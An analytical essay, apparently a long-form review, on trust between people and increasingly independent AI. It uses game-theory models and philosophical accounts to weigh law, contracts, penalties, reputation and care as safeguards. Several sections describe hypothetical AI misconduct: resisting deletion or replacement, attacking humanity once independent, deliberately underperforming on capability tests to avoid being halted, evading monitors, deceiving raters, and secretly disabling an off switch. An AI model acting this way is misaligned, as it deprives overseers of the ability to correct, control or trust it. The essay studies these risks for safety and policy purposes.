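In the earlier example, when B's outside option had risen to w = 9, B's stake in A was worth 9 and the temptation to cheat was 20, so B cheated. A penalty of at least 11 would make B honest again. If w rose to 10, B would lose nothing by ending the relationship, so the penalty would have to be at least 20. If B had only an even chance of getting caught, these minimum penalties would double to 22 and 40.

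A does not have to impose the penalty, but somebody does, and B has to expect it.

### Living on what people own

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what future robots value than about whether those robots obey the law. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his central passage, which compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the residents to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". People among robots would likewise live comfortably on income from their property and watch the robots' world.

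Hanson's argument depends mostly on a further condition, that the law protecting people's property also governs the robots' dealings with one another. The robots would then have their own reasons to uphold it, because a robot that saw others seize a person's land might worry about its own.

Suppose secure property adds 200 a year to the AI economy, and the AIs could gain 10 a year by seizing everything people own. They would come out ahead only if the seizure reduced the benefit of secure property by less than 5 per cent. If that benefit grows a hundredfold along with the economy, and the gain from seizure is still 10, the limit falls to 0.05 per cent. So growth strengthens this protection, unless people's property becomes more valuable at the same rate, as land might.

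But the AIs might be able to make an exception to property rights that applies only to people. If they could take from people and not from one another, every AI's property would remain safe, just as land titles in London were no less secure after Europeans took land in the Americas. Ageing AI systems would worry about an exception for anyone who had stopped being productive, as Barnett hoped, but not about one limited to humans.

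Hanson's argument also works only if there are several AIs with different goals, because a single AI would have no other AIs to keep the peace with. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) say it is plausible that the first AI of roughly human ability would act as one decision-maker, even if its owners copied it millions of times.

Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. He answers that it would be either another AI, whose care for people would matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which he counts as a form of alignment. This leaves out Hanson's best case, in which AIs that care nothing for people enforce a common law because they need it themselves. That case is possible, but people would be safe only as long as the AIs found it too risky or too much trouble to exclude them.

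### Two sides that both expect an attack

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, start from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner may delete or retrain at will. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI would pursue its own goals better if it prevented its replacement, but the police and the courts would side with the owner.

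Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, people and AIs. Each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, since a weaker blow would invite reprisals. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI down or changing its goals. The payoffs are:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
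| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is an assumption. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought less than 3,000, each side would attack only if it expected an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

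Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help. It already expects people to shut it down if they can, so a fine or criminal penalty could not make its prospects worse.

### What people's promises add

People might instead promise not to delete AIs or change their goals. In a second version of the game, a law forbids both, but people can still make an AI work for them. An AI that obeys now gets 1,500 instead of 0, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

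Oddly, this peace would be at risk if people stopped exploiting the AI and left it alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them, compared with 3,000 for staying peaceful.

It would also be fragile. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of this to make it obey, while keeping more than 3,000 for themselves, and the two shares would total more than 4,000.

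The harder problem is that the AI has little reason to believe the promise. Every concession leaves people worse off, so they would gain by withdrawing it later. If the AI expects them to do so one day, both sides expect to play the original game in the last round, and the same backward reasoning that destroyed trust between A and B leads them to attack immediately. People's promises therefore add little unless someone enforces them or people have their own reason to keep them.

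### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They don't think AIs need the vote. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

An ordinary sale can be modeled as a small Prisoner's Dilemma. If buyer and seller both keep their word, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. A party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, so without a court neither keeps its word. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

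A contract between people and an AI not to go to war would fail because nobody would be left to sue the winner. But a court can enforce small bargains, such as one in which people give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of such bargains would create so much wealth over time that both sides would lose more by fighting than they could gain.

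Their starting payoffs let us estimate how much trade this takes. An AI that attacks peaceful people gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, or 2,000 more. If it gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, its future trade is worth nine times what it earns from trade in a single round. Trade must then bring it at least 222 a round to outweigh the gain from attacking, and the same is true for people.

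Even with that much trade, each side would attack if it expected the other to, because 1,000 is better than nothing. So the trade makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving everyone the same idea of what others will do.

The proposal also makes penalties more useful. A court can penalize an AI that has savings and customers by taking them away, but an AI that expects deletion has nothing to lose.

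Salib and Goldstein argue that trade discourages violence, citing research that countries with close economic ties seem less likely to fight. There are serious exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other before going to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein also compare AIs to companies, which pursue their own ends and mostly honour their contracts. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies employ people, sell to people and have directors whom a court can send to prison.

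An AI could also spend its earnings on the robots and power stations it would need to manage without people. Salib and Goldstein consider the general danger that AIs would use these rights to become more powerful, and conclude that the rights would still do more good than harm. That may be true of an AI that will depend on people for decades, but one close to independence could use each bargain to reach sooner the point where it has no reason to bargain with people.

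### The AIs that the proposal leaves out

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, a wide range around human ability. People can just switch off weaker systems. On their view, law can do little about the strongest systems, which could reliably overpower humanity. Such systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking.

The proposal therefore doesn't cover the case in which need has completely ended. Salib and Goldstein expect that case to be further off than many people think, because comparative advantage might make trade with people worthwhile even for a superintelligent AI. But, as the earlier examples showed, the resources that keep a person alive might be worth more to such an AI than her work.

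They also compare the arrangement to the small cleaner fish that swim safely into the mouths of predators and eat debris from their teeth. The comparison fits AIs of moderate power well, but it gives little reassurance about stronger ones, since the predator spares the cleaner for the benefit of being cleaned.

Mohseni objects that contract and property rights support repeated trade only while the AI gains more from further trade than from betrayal, and that the gains from trading with people vanish as it becomes independent of them. In the game above, an independent AI would gain the same 2,000 by attacking and would have no future trade to lose. It might still want courts for its dealings with other AIs, but then people would be relying on Hanson's argument.

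### Penalties that shrink as the AI grows

Penalties could in principle work on an AI that gains nothing from people. If people need a 0.2 share of the resources, Mohseni's condition for fighting implies that such an AI must lose more than 0.2 of its potential output in a breakdown for penalties to work.

Before the AI is fully independent, penalties and need can work together. For a bargain to leave people better off than before AI, their contribution to the AI's output, 1 − θ, plus the damage they could do, γ, must exceed the share they need. Suppose they need 20 per cent, contribute 10 per cent of the AI's output and could destroy another 15 per cent. Neither figure is enough alone, but together they make 25 per cent, so such a bargain is still possible, provided people can keep working on a share of that size.

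The same damage matters less to an AI that can produce more, just as a parking fine that deters a student may not deter a millionaire. Suppose people can always destroy 30 units of output, perhaps by cutting power lines. If the AI could produce 100 units, they can destroy 30 per cent of its output, which is enough to protect them. At 150 units the share is 20 per cent, which is no longer enough, and at 1,000 units it is 3 per cent.

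Growth also makes people easier to satisfy, which partly offsets this. They need a share of 1/s, where s is the productivity of resources in their hands. If κ is the AI's potential output and people can destroy 30 units of it, they are protected as long as:

1/s < 30/κ, or s > κ/30

At κ = 150, s has to be above 5, and at κ = 1,000 it has to be above 33. A fixed penalty therefore remains effective only if technology raises the productivity of people's resources as fast as that of the AI's.

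A legislature could avoid the problem on paper by setting the fine as a percentage of the AI's output, such as a fifth. But an AI that can defend its own machines may refuse to pay, and collecting the fine by force gets harder as the AI grows. The enforcer would have to grow too, probably by relying on other AI systems.

People must also be willing to carry out the threat. If hospitals and food supplies came to depend on the AI's data centres, destroying those centres would also hurt people, so the AI might doubt that people would do it.

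Even a credible penalty gives the AI a different kind of stake from the one Hardin described. Like the gunman's victim, an AI that feared people's sabotage would gain by making sabotage impossible. Mohseni similarly says that a relationship held together only by such penalties is not a mutualism, because the AI would do better without people. He still recommends that people keep their ability to impose penalties, since they would have no other leverage over an AI that did not depend on them.

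### Would other AIs shun one that betrayed people?

Reputation could deter an AI from cheating people without people having to punish it. An AI that no longer needs people may still need other AIs, and it would lose more than it gained by cheating people if enough of those AIs then stopped dealing with it. For example, if its dealings with other AIs are worth 100 and it could gain 20 by betraying people, losing just over a fifth of those dealings would be enough to deter it.

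If an AI betrays people, whether its other partners would leave depends on what they learn from the betrayal. Customers keep buying from a butcher who kills pigs because it gives them no reason to think he will cheat them. Likewise, an AI that betrays people because they can't retaliate has shown only how it treats those who can't, so another AI with plenty of leverage over it has little to fear.

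An AI could have an excellent reputation among other AIs even if it had treated people terribly. Other AIs would have more reason to object if its betrayal of people broke the kind of contract AIs use with one another, if they expected to be weak themselves one day, or if they did business with the people it harmed.

AIs that did disapprove might leave the shunning to others, because each would lose a useful partner by refusing to deal with the offender, while all would benefit if the offender behaved better. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, report that many social theorists have raised this objection to relying on norms. If people won't clean the streets because each hopes others will, the same reasoning suggests that they will also leave it to others to enforce a norm of cleanliness, so the norm won't solve the problem.

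Mohseni shows how such enforcement could collapse. In his model, considerate AIs leave people a share of their resources and selfish AIs keep everything. Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, so selfish AIs spread unless the considerate ones punish them enough. Suppose considerate AIs leave people 20 per cent, and a selfish AI loses half its resources if caught. If the chance of being caught is fixed, selfish AIs die out when it is above 40 per cent and take over when it is below.

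If the AIs police one another, the chance of being caught falls as selfish AIs become more common, because selfish AIs do not report each other. Let x be the share that considerate AIs leave to people, σ the fraction of its resources that a selfish AI loses when caught, and q the chance of catching it when almost all the AIs are considerate. Selfish AIs take over once their share of the population passes:

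1 − x/(σq)

With x = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and q = 0.8, punishment drives out selfish AIs if they make up less than half of the population, but above that tipping point it becomes too rare and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends that the monitors come from outside the population of AIs they monitor. The model depends on the assumption that considerate AIs will do the monitoring, which the free-rider objection puts in doubt.

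### The wish to be well thought of

In 1995 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the wish to be well thought of can make people trustworthy. He returned to the idea in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004). When A openly relies on B, A shows or promises a good opinion of B. If B wants it, B has a reason not to let A down. So A may be able to trust B without knowing anything about B's character, because trusting B helps create the motive A is counting on.

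A tourist who asks a stranger to watch her suitcase may be relying on how he feels about being trusted. He may enjoy the compliment of being asked, and he would be ashamed if she came back to find the suitcase gone. He gains nothing else from the favour, and he has no continuing relationship with her to protect because he will never see her again.

Esteem also makes the free-rider problem less serious. A shopkeeper who refuses to serve a cheat loses a sale, but she loses nothing by thinking badly of him.

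Reputation would protect people from an AI only if the AI wanted their good opinion. This is plausible, since companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings. But a system that wants approval can sometimes get it by deceiving the people who judge it, and harm that nobody noticed would not lower their opinion of it. An AI that wanted admiration from anyone at all could also build other AIs to admire it.

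People would be safer if the AI wanted esteem from humans in particular and wanted to deserve it. Such an AI would still need people in one respect, even if it could run every power station by itself. But engineers would have to give it this desire, and if they could do that reliably, they could perhaps make it care about people directly.

Reputation also has to belong to someone people can identify. Pettit asked whether people can form this kind of trust through the Internet alone, where they know little about each other. A user of an AI service may not even know whether today's system is the one she used yesterday, and a developer can withdraw a system with a bad reputation and release a near copy under a new name.

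### When both sides see the end of need coming

Knowing that need will end can undermine trust long before the need ends. If A and B both know that B's outside option will improve sharply in the eleventh round and A can't pay more, B cheats from the first round. They do better if neither knows when this will happen. Suppose B has a chance h each round of no longer needing A for good. B then weights the next round with A at 0.9 × (1 − h). With the original numbers, B stays honest if this weight is at least 0.71, so h has to be below about 21 per cent.

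That calculation concerns the rising side's temptation, but the declining side is tempted to fight while it can still win. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explained some wars as results of this commitment problem, in which the declining side attacks first because it can't rely on the rising side's promises.

This can happen even when both sides would prefer peace. In an invented example, people and an AI have 100 to divide this year and 100 next year. A fight would destroy a fifth of each year's total from the year it began, and the winner would keep the rest. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight this year, but only 20 per cent next year.

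If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 160 = 128. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole 100 this year. Next year it will need to offer them only 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is what they could expect from fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 116, so people fight.

Suppose the AI could bind itself to give people 30 next year as well as everything this year. People would get 130 by waiting. The AI would get 70, compared with the 32 it could expect from a fight. It would gladly make this promise, but people know that next year it would have no reason to give them more than 16.

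Salib and Goldstein describe the same danger, often called the Thucydides Trap after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They argue that contracts avoid it because trade creates new wealth, while a promise not to delete an AI only moves wealth from people to the AI. In the example, waiting would be worth more than fighting if trade earned people more than 12 next year. But the AI would also have to let them keep those earnings once it was stronger, and it would have little reason to if it no longer gained from the trade.

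In Mohseni's version, people can halt the development of more capable AI after the first period and keep their current terms, and they do so if they expect a worse bargain later. One of his worked examples covers a range of levels of later independence and bargaining power. When the AI did not care about people, people halted development in 65 per cent of the cases even though some later division of resources would have been better for both sides. This figure depends on the numbers he chose and does not measure how likely such a halt is.

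Halting may cost people a lot of wealth, but it could still be the right choice. It counts as wasteful in the calculation only because a better deal would be possible if the AI could commit to it.

### Hidden strength

Mohseni also cites a separate paper by Goldstein on whether AI and humanity will go to war. Goldstein argues that commitment problems are unusually likely between people and AI, and so are failures of information, in which one side misjudges the other.

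An AI might have good reason to cause such a misjudgement. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If a highly capable AI values continuing at 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught when it underperforms on purpose, it gains an expected 70 by hiding its ability. It will hide its ability if it would lose less than 70 by doing so.

In Mohseni's model, this is true of every highly capable AI, including those that care about people, as long as highly capable AIs are not too common. A poor test result would then not show that an AI was weak, and catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was hostile. He notes that researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

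He concludes that people should not decide whether to halt an AI based on capability alone. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because capability is much of what makes an AI dangerous to people who have lost their leverage, and an AI's motives are probably harder to test than its skills.

### Why terms are best made early

A binding agreement would remove the reason to fight or halt development in these examples. Mohseni argues that people should seek one while they can still stop the transition, because the two sides would have to bargain over its terms. In the earlier example with θ and δ both at 0.5, people got a share of about 0.24 when bargaining power was equal and about 0.11 when the AI had most of it. An agreement that fixed people's share permanently would keep it at the level negotiated when the two sides signed.

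Setting terms early may also help them last. Salib and Goldstein point out that changing the law is slow and difficult because so many people have to agree on the new rule. A rule that gave people a permanent claim on the income from AI would therefore be harder to overturn if it was already old when AI became independent, but only for those who still had to work through courts and parliaments.

The agreement would also have to bind an AI that might one day outthink whoever enforces it. A government could make a company deposit money against future harm, but losing the deposit would matter little to an AI that no longer used human banks. Monitors could inspect the AI's data centres only while it had to let them in. Once people lost their leverage, the agreement would hold only if other AIs had their own reasons to enforce it, or if the AI's own goals made it want to keep its word.

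Nobody yet knows how to build either of these reliably. In the meantime, people can use their leverage to gain time, for instance by barring companies from building self-maintaining systems until someone has shown how to hold such systems to an agreement. Mohseni thinks people should use this time to develop ways to check what an AI values, enforce its commitments and give it goals that it can satisfy with limited resources.

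## Can people trust an AI that cares about them but does not need them?

An AI whose goals included people's welfare would have a reason to treat them well even after it stopped needing them. In the running example, if B's outside option has risen to w = 10, B loses nothing when the relationship ends and gains 20 by cheating. But if cheating would make A lose 50, and B counts each unit of A's loss as half a unit of its own, B would also lose 25. That is more than the 20 it would gain, so B does not cheat.

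Care reduces the temptation to cheat, whereas a stake in future rounds outweighs it. Care therefore works even in a round that both sides know is the last, so they have no reason to expect cheating there and reason backward to cheating in the first round. But B's care may be too weak in a given case. If A lost only 30 from the betrayal, B would count that loss as 15 and cheat.

### Accounts of trust that never relied on need

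Many philosophers would accept that we can trust someone who does not need us. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier held that trusting people means relying on their good will. As a first approximation, she defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Baier gave the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who have nowhere else to go may keep buying there without trust, relying on a security guard to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least while that wish costs him nothing, and only this is trust in Baier's sense.

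The need in her account is the truster's. People can't look after everything they value on their own, so they let others help care for their children, health and savings. Anyone in a position to look after these things is also in a position to harm them. An AI that ran hospitals and power grids would be in this position whether or not it needed the patients and customers.

Good will alone does not make someone trustworthy. Baier imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well, but the parents trusted him only to look after the child. A benevolent AI could overstep more seriously, for example by closing a woman's struggling business because it was sure she would be happier in a job.

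The philosopher Karen Jones once defended an account like Baier's, but she came to think that "good will" was either too narrow or too vague. If it means friendly feeling, it leaves out a conscientious doctor who feels no warmth for her patient. If it also covers conscientiousness, honesty and integrity, it means little more than having some good motive. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she proposed instead that B is trustworthy to A in some area if B is competent in it and would treat A's counting on B as a compelling reason to act.

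Affection or professional duty can make someone responsive in this way, but fear cannot, because a frightened person is attending to the punishment and would ignore A's expectations if the punishment went away. Jones thinks self-interest fails for the same reason. She uses Hardin's own example, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant, Trifonov, and an army officer make money together with army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return what he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

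Hardin could answer that his account predicts this, since Trifonov had nothing more to gain from the officer. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the officer had ever trusted Trifonov or just relied on him for a while. On either view, people should not expect better from an AI that treated them well only for what it could get from them.

Katherine Hawley's 2019 account depends even less on motives. On her view, trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, partly by refusing ones they may be unable to meet. An AI could meet this standard without liking or needing anyone. But the standard protects only people the AI has a commitment to. If it had no commitment to a group of farmers, spoken or unspoken, it could take their fields and still be trustworthy in Hawley's sense.

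An AI might also care about people in general and still be untrustworthy to a particular person. If it wanted to maximize human happiness, it might break its promise to one patient to free a bed for two others. On Jones's account, a trustworthy AI would at least have to give serious weight to the fact that this patient was counting on it. She accepts that people can count on someone for incompatible things, as when both sides in a war count on the same spy, and she therefore doubts that trustworthiness is a virtue. An AI with millions of users would face such conflicts constantly.

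### Whether care fits Hardin's account

Hardin accepted moral commitment as another basis for trust but thought it much less common than encapsulated interest. His judgement was about people and may not apply to AI systems, because developers have some choice about what to train them to value.

He objects that character cannot explain why one person may be right to trust B and another to distrust B. This objection is weaker when applied to an AI that treats all its users alike. It would be as strong as before if the AI cared only about its owner or the citizens of one country, because other people would then be right to distrust it.

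Love is harder to fit into Hardin's account of trust. On Cook's broad reading of that account, a mother who identifies with her child encapsulates the child's interests, meaning that she treats them as part of her own. An AI that reliably acted for a person's good would encapsulate that person's interests in the same way.

But an AI that cares about someone might not want their relationship to continue. Suppose a lonely man talks to an AI for ten hours a day and would be better off seeing friends. An AI with a stake in keeping his business would try to keep him, while one that cared about him would encourage him to go and would still wish him well if he never came back. The AI that cares counts his interests among its own, as Hardin required, but its reason for doing so doesn't depend on the relationship continuing, so it fits Hardin's account only if we remove need from that account.

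Woodruff (2008), reviewing *Cooperation Without Trust?*, asked whether incentives could really lead one person to take another's interests "to heart", as Cook, Hardin and Levi had suggested. Incentives may sometimes help people come to care about each other, as when loyalty grew between Orma cattle owners and the herders they paid well. Nobody knows whether an AI that began by needing people would come to care about them in the same way, so developers would be unwise to count on it.

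### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises his paper of the same name. Ryan calls predicting behaviour from past performance mere reliance, a standard AI would easily meet. He points out that people sometimes have to trust someone despite their record, as when they make peace with an enemy who has fought them until that day.

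Ryan holds that genuine trust requires the trusted party to act from good will or from a commitment to the person trusting it. He thinks an AI can do neither, because it has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. In his view, responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use it.

Pedeferri replies "not yet". Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks. Pedeferri suggests that a conscious AI might one day meet Ryan's requirements, though consciousness alone would not make it a moral agent.

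Another reply works whether or not the AI is conscious. Ryan accepts that engineers may program an AI to have motivational states, and denies only that it could consciously feel anything. On Jones's account, trustworthiness depends on what someone treats as a reason, and a system might treat a patient's reliance on it as a reason without feeling anything. Jones was writing about human beings and might not accept this extension. But a patient in a hospital run by an AI would mainly want to know whether it would keep her alive when it gained nothing from it.

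Ryan's argument about responsibility is stronger. When an AI harms someone today, the victim can seek compensation from the company behind it. If an AI ran and defended its own machines, there would be no such company, and people might have no way to hold the AI responsible.

### Maternal instinct and deference

According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. The comparison fits the problem well because a mother is far more capable than her baby and could live without it, yet usually looks after it.

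Comparing a caring AI to a mother also has uncomfortable implications. A mother may favour her own child at the expense of other people's. She makes almost every decision for a baby, which is reasonable because the baby can't make them and will one day grow up. Adults looked after by an AI could already make their own decisions, and might never become its equals. Engineers also can't learn from the comparison how to give a machine a maternal instinct.

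Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, argues that a machine designed to satisfy human preferences, but uncertain what they are, "will defer to human control actions" (quoted by Mohseni).

Suppose such a machine is considering a plan for someone, and it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 5 on average if she stops the plan only when it would hurt her. A machine that wanted only what she wanted would therefore let her switch it off.

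The machine defers to her because she has information it lacks. It still needs her in this respect, but this need can end too. If the machine became 95 per cent sure that the plan would help her, going ahead would be worth 9.2 and waiting 9.5, so it would still wait. If she also made the wrong choice one time in twenty, waiting would be worth about 9.0, and the machine would go ahead without waiting for her decision.

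This would do no harm on average if the machine's confidence were justified. But if it had misunderstood what she wanted, it would stop deferring just when she most needed to correct it. She may also want the final say for its own sake, in which case the machine should count overruling her as a harm in itself.

### How much care is enough?

Mohseni measures how much an AI cares about people by a number α, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (it cares about nothing else). The AI gives a weight of α to people's payoff and 1 − α to the output of its own goal.

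Suppose the AI is fully independent, so it gets nothing back for the resources it leaves to people. If they need a share x to be as well off as before AI, leaving it to them costs the AI κx units of its own output, where κ is its capability. In return, people's payoff rises from 0 to its pre-AI level, b. The AI would rather do this than keep everything only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, so its care must be above:

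κx/(κx + b)

This minimum holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it must care more than this, because it decides how much to leave people one small piece at a time, and the last farms and power stations they need benefit them less than the first. The care required is then κ/(κ + m), where m is the rate at which extra resources raise people's payoff once they hold the share x.

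In the earlier examples, x was 0.2 and b was about 0.632, which makes m about 1.84:

| Capability (κ) | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These numbers depend on the units we use to measure the two payoffs, so 0.97 means little by itself. But if people's needs stay the same, the care required approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever units we choose.

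This result depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable. To restore people's earlier standard of living, the AI gives up 0.2 units of output at κ = 1 and 20 units at κ = 100, so it has to care much more about that benefit at κ = 100.

If technology instead made the resources people hold a hundred times more productive as the AI's capability rose from 1 to 100, people would need a share of only 0.002. The AI would again give up 0.2 units, and the care required would be the same as at κ = 1.

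The AI might also have a goal that did not become more valuable to it as it became more capable. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of parameter values. The AI needed care of at least 0.9 in about 42 per cent of them when the goal's value grew with capability, and in none when it did not. Among the combinations where people were weakest, the median care required was 0.98 when the goal's value grew and 0.51 when it did not.

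If an AI only had to spare the sunlight that falls on Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion of the resources, the minimum care at κ = 100 would be less than one in ten million.

Even an AI with a limited goal needs to care about people somewhat if they want to be able to correct it. Let c be the weight people give to this control, ρ the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and g how much the AI values its goal, which is at most 1. Mohseni finds that if the AI has all the bargaining power, its care for people must be at least ρg/(ρg + c).

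With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the AI's care for people needs to be 0.17 if the chance of correction is one in ten, and 0.5 if it is one in two. More effective oversight requires a more caring AI because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

### Caring about the wrong thing, or not quite enough

Developers may try to teach an AI to care about people by training it on something they can measure, such as users' ratings. Mohseni supposes that a fraction ψ of this measure follows people's real payoff and the rest is constant. The AI then bargains as if its care were only:

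αψ/(1 − α + αψ)

At α = 0.97 and ψ = 0.5, the AI's effective care is 0.94, which is below the minimum at κ = 100. If ψ is 0.1, effective care falls to 0.76. These estimates may be too optimistic, because they assume the AI can't change the rest of the measure, for instance by deceiving the people who rate it.

Moderate care can also make cooperation harder. In Mohseni's example of wasteful halts to AI development, people halted it in 65 per cent of cases when the AI did not care about them and in 86 per cent when its care was 0.8. The more caring AI gave them better terms at the start, so they had more to lose when it became more capable and its care was no longer enough to maintain those terms. At 0.99 they halted development in 43 per cent of cases, and from 0.998 upwards they never did.

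### Why care may not last

In Mohseni's model, selfish AIs would replace those that cared enough about people if the penalties for selfishness were too small, even if most AIs were caring to begin with. A penalty can be anything that reduces selfish AIs' resources, including customers leaving or developers retiring them.

A penalty that is too small only delays the outcome. If caring AIs leave people 20 per cent of their resources and selfish ones can expect to lose 15 per cent to it, the selfish ones still take over, though they initially spread only a quarter as fast as without a penalty. This can happen even if no individual AI stops caring, because companies might run more copies of the system that keeps more of its output for further growth.

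AIs that care about people may each leave the giving to the others, because a caring AI benefits when people do well even if another AI helped them. Mohseni finds that an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given all it has. The most caring AIs therefore grow most slowly. If even one AI cares less than a single independent AI would need to for people's share to stay above the pre-AI baseline, that share eventually falls to the baseline or below it.

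Mohseni ran a simulation that began with 80 per cent of the AIs having a care level of at least 0.99 and only 1 per cent having none. The AIs then became more capable, more independent and harder to monitor. With a fixed mix of AIs, people's average payoff fell below the baseline three quarters of the way through this process. When less caring AIs could spread, it did so after 68, 49 or 29 per cent of the process, depending on how fast they spread. The exact timing depends on the values Mohseni chose.

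Developers could prevent this by copying only the systems that treat people well, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. This works only while people control the copying and can tell which systems those are, as Lo and Zhao also found for helpful AI.

### How would anyone know that an AI cares?

People can check much of an AI's dependence on them without understanding its motives in detail. Inspectors can find out who makes its chips, how long its power stations would run without human workers, and whether it could get what people supply from another source. Mohseni recommends monitoring this dependence as well as capability.

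Care is much harder to check, because an AI that doesn't care about people has good reason to treat them well while it still needs them. Suppose people initially see an even chance that a system cares, and that a caring system would pass every test while an uncaring one would fail one in twenty. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it cares rises to only about 63 per cent. If an uncaring system would never fail, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many tests the system passes.

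Farmers who kept their old horses after buying tractors gave better evidence of affection than farmers who still needed theirs for work. Similarly, people would learn most about an AI's care from how it behaved when it believed it did not need them and could not be punished. Developers could simulate that situation, but a capable AI might recognise the test. Waiting for the real situation would expose people to the harm they were trying to avoid.

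Jones wants trustworthy people to show through their conduct what others can count on them for, because asking for trust gives no one a reason to grant it. An AI that wanted to exploit people's trust could imitate such conduct, so the best evidence would be acts that an uncaring AI would avoid because they would set back its own goals too much. For example, an AI might help people build a reliable off switch for it. Even this would prove little if the AI secretly knew how to disable the switch.

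Trusting someone can help make them trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend the family car to a teenager they think may well misuse it, hoping that their trust will encourage more responsible behaviour. The parents can take back the keys if the teenager misuses the car. People could take a similar risk with an AI by giving it responsibilities that they can withdraw. This approach would not work for the power to manage without people, because they might be unable to take that power back if the AI turned out not to care about them.
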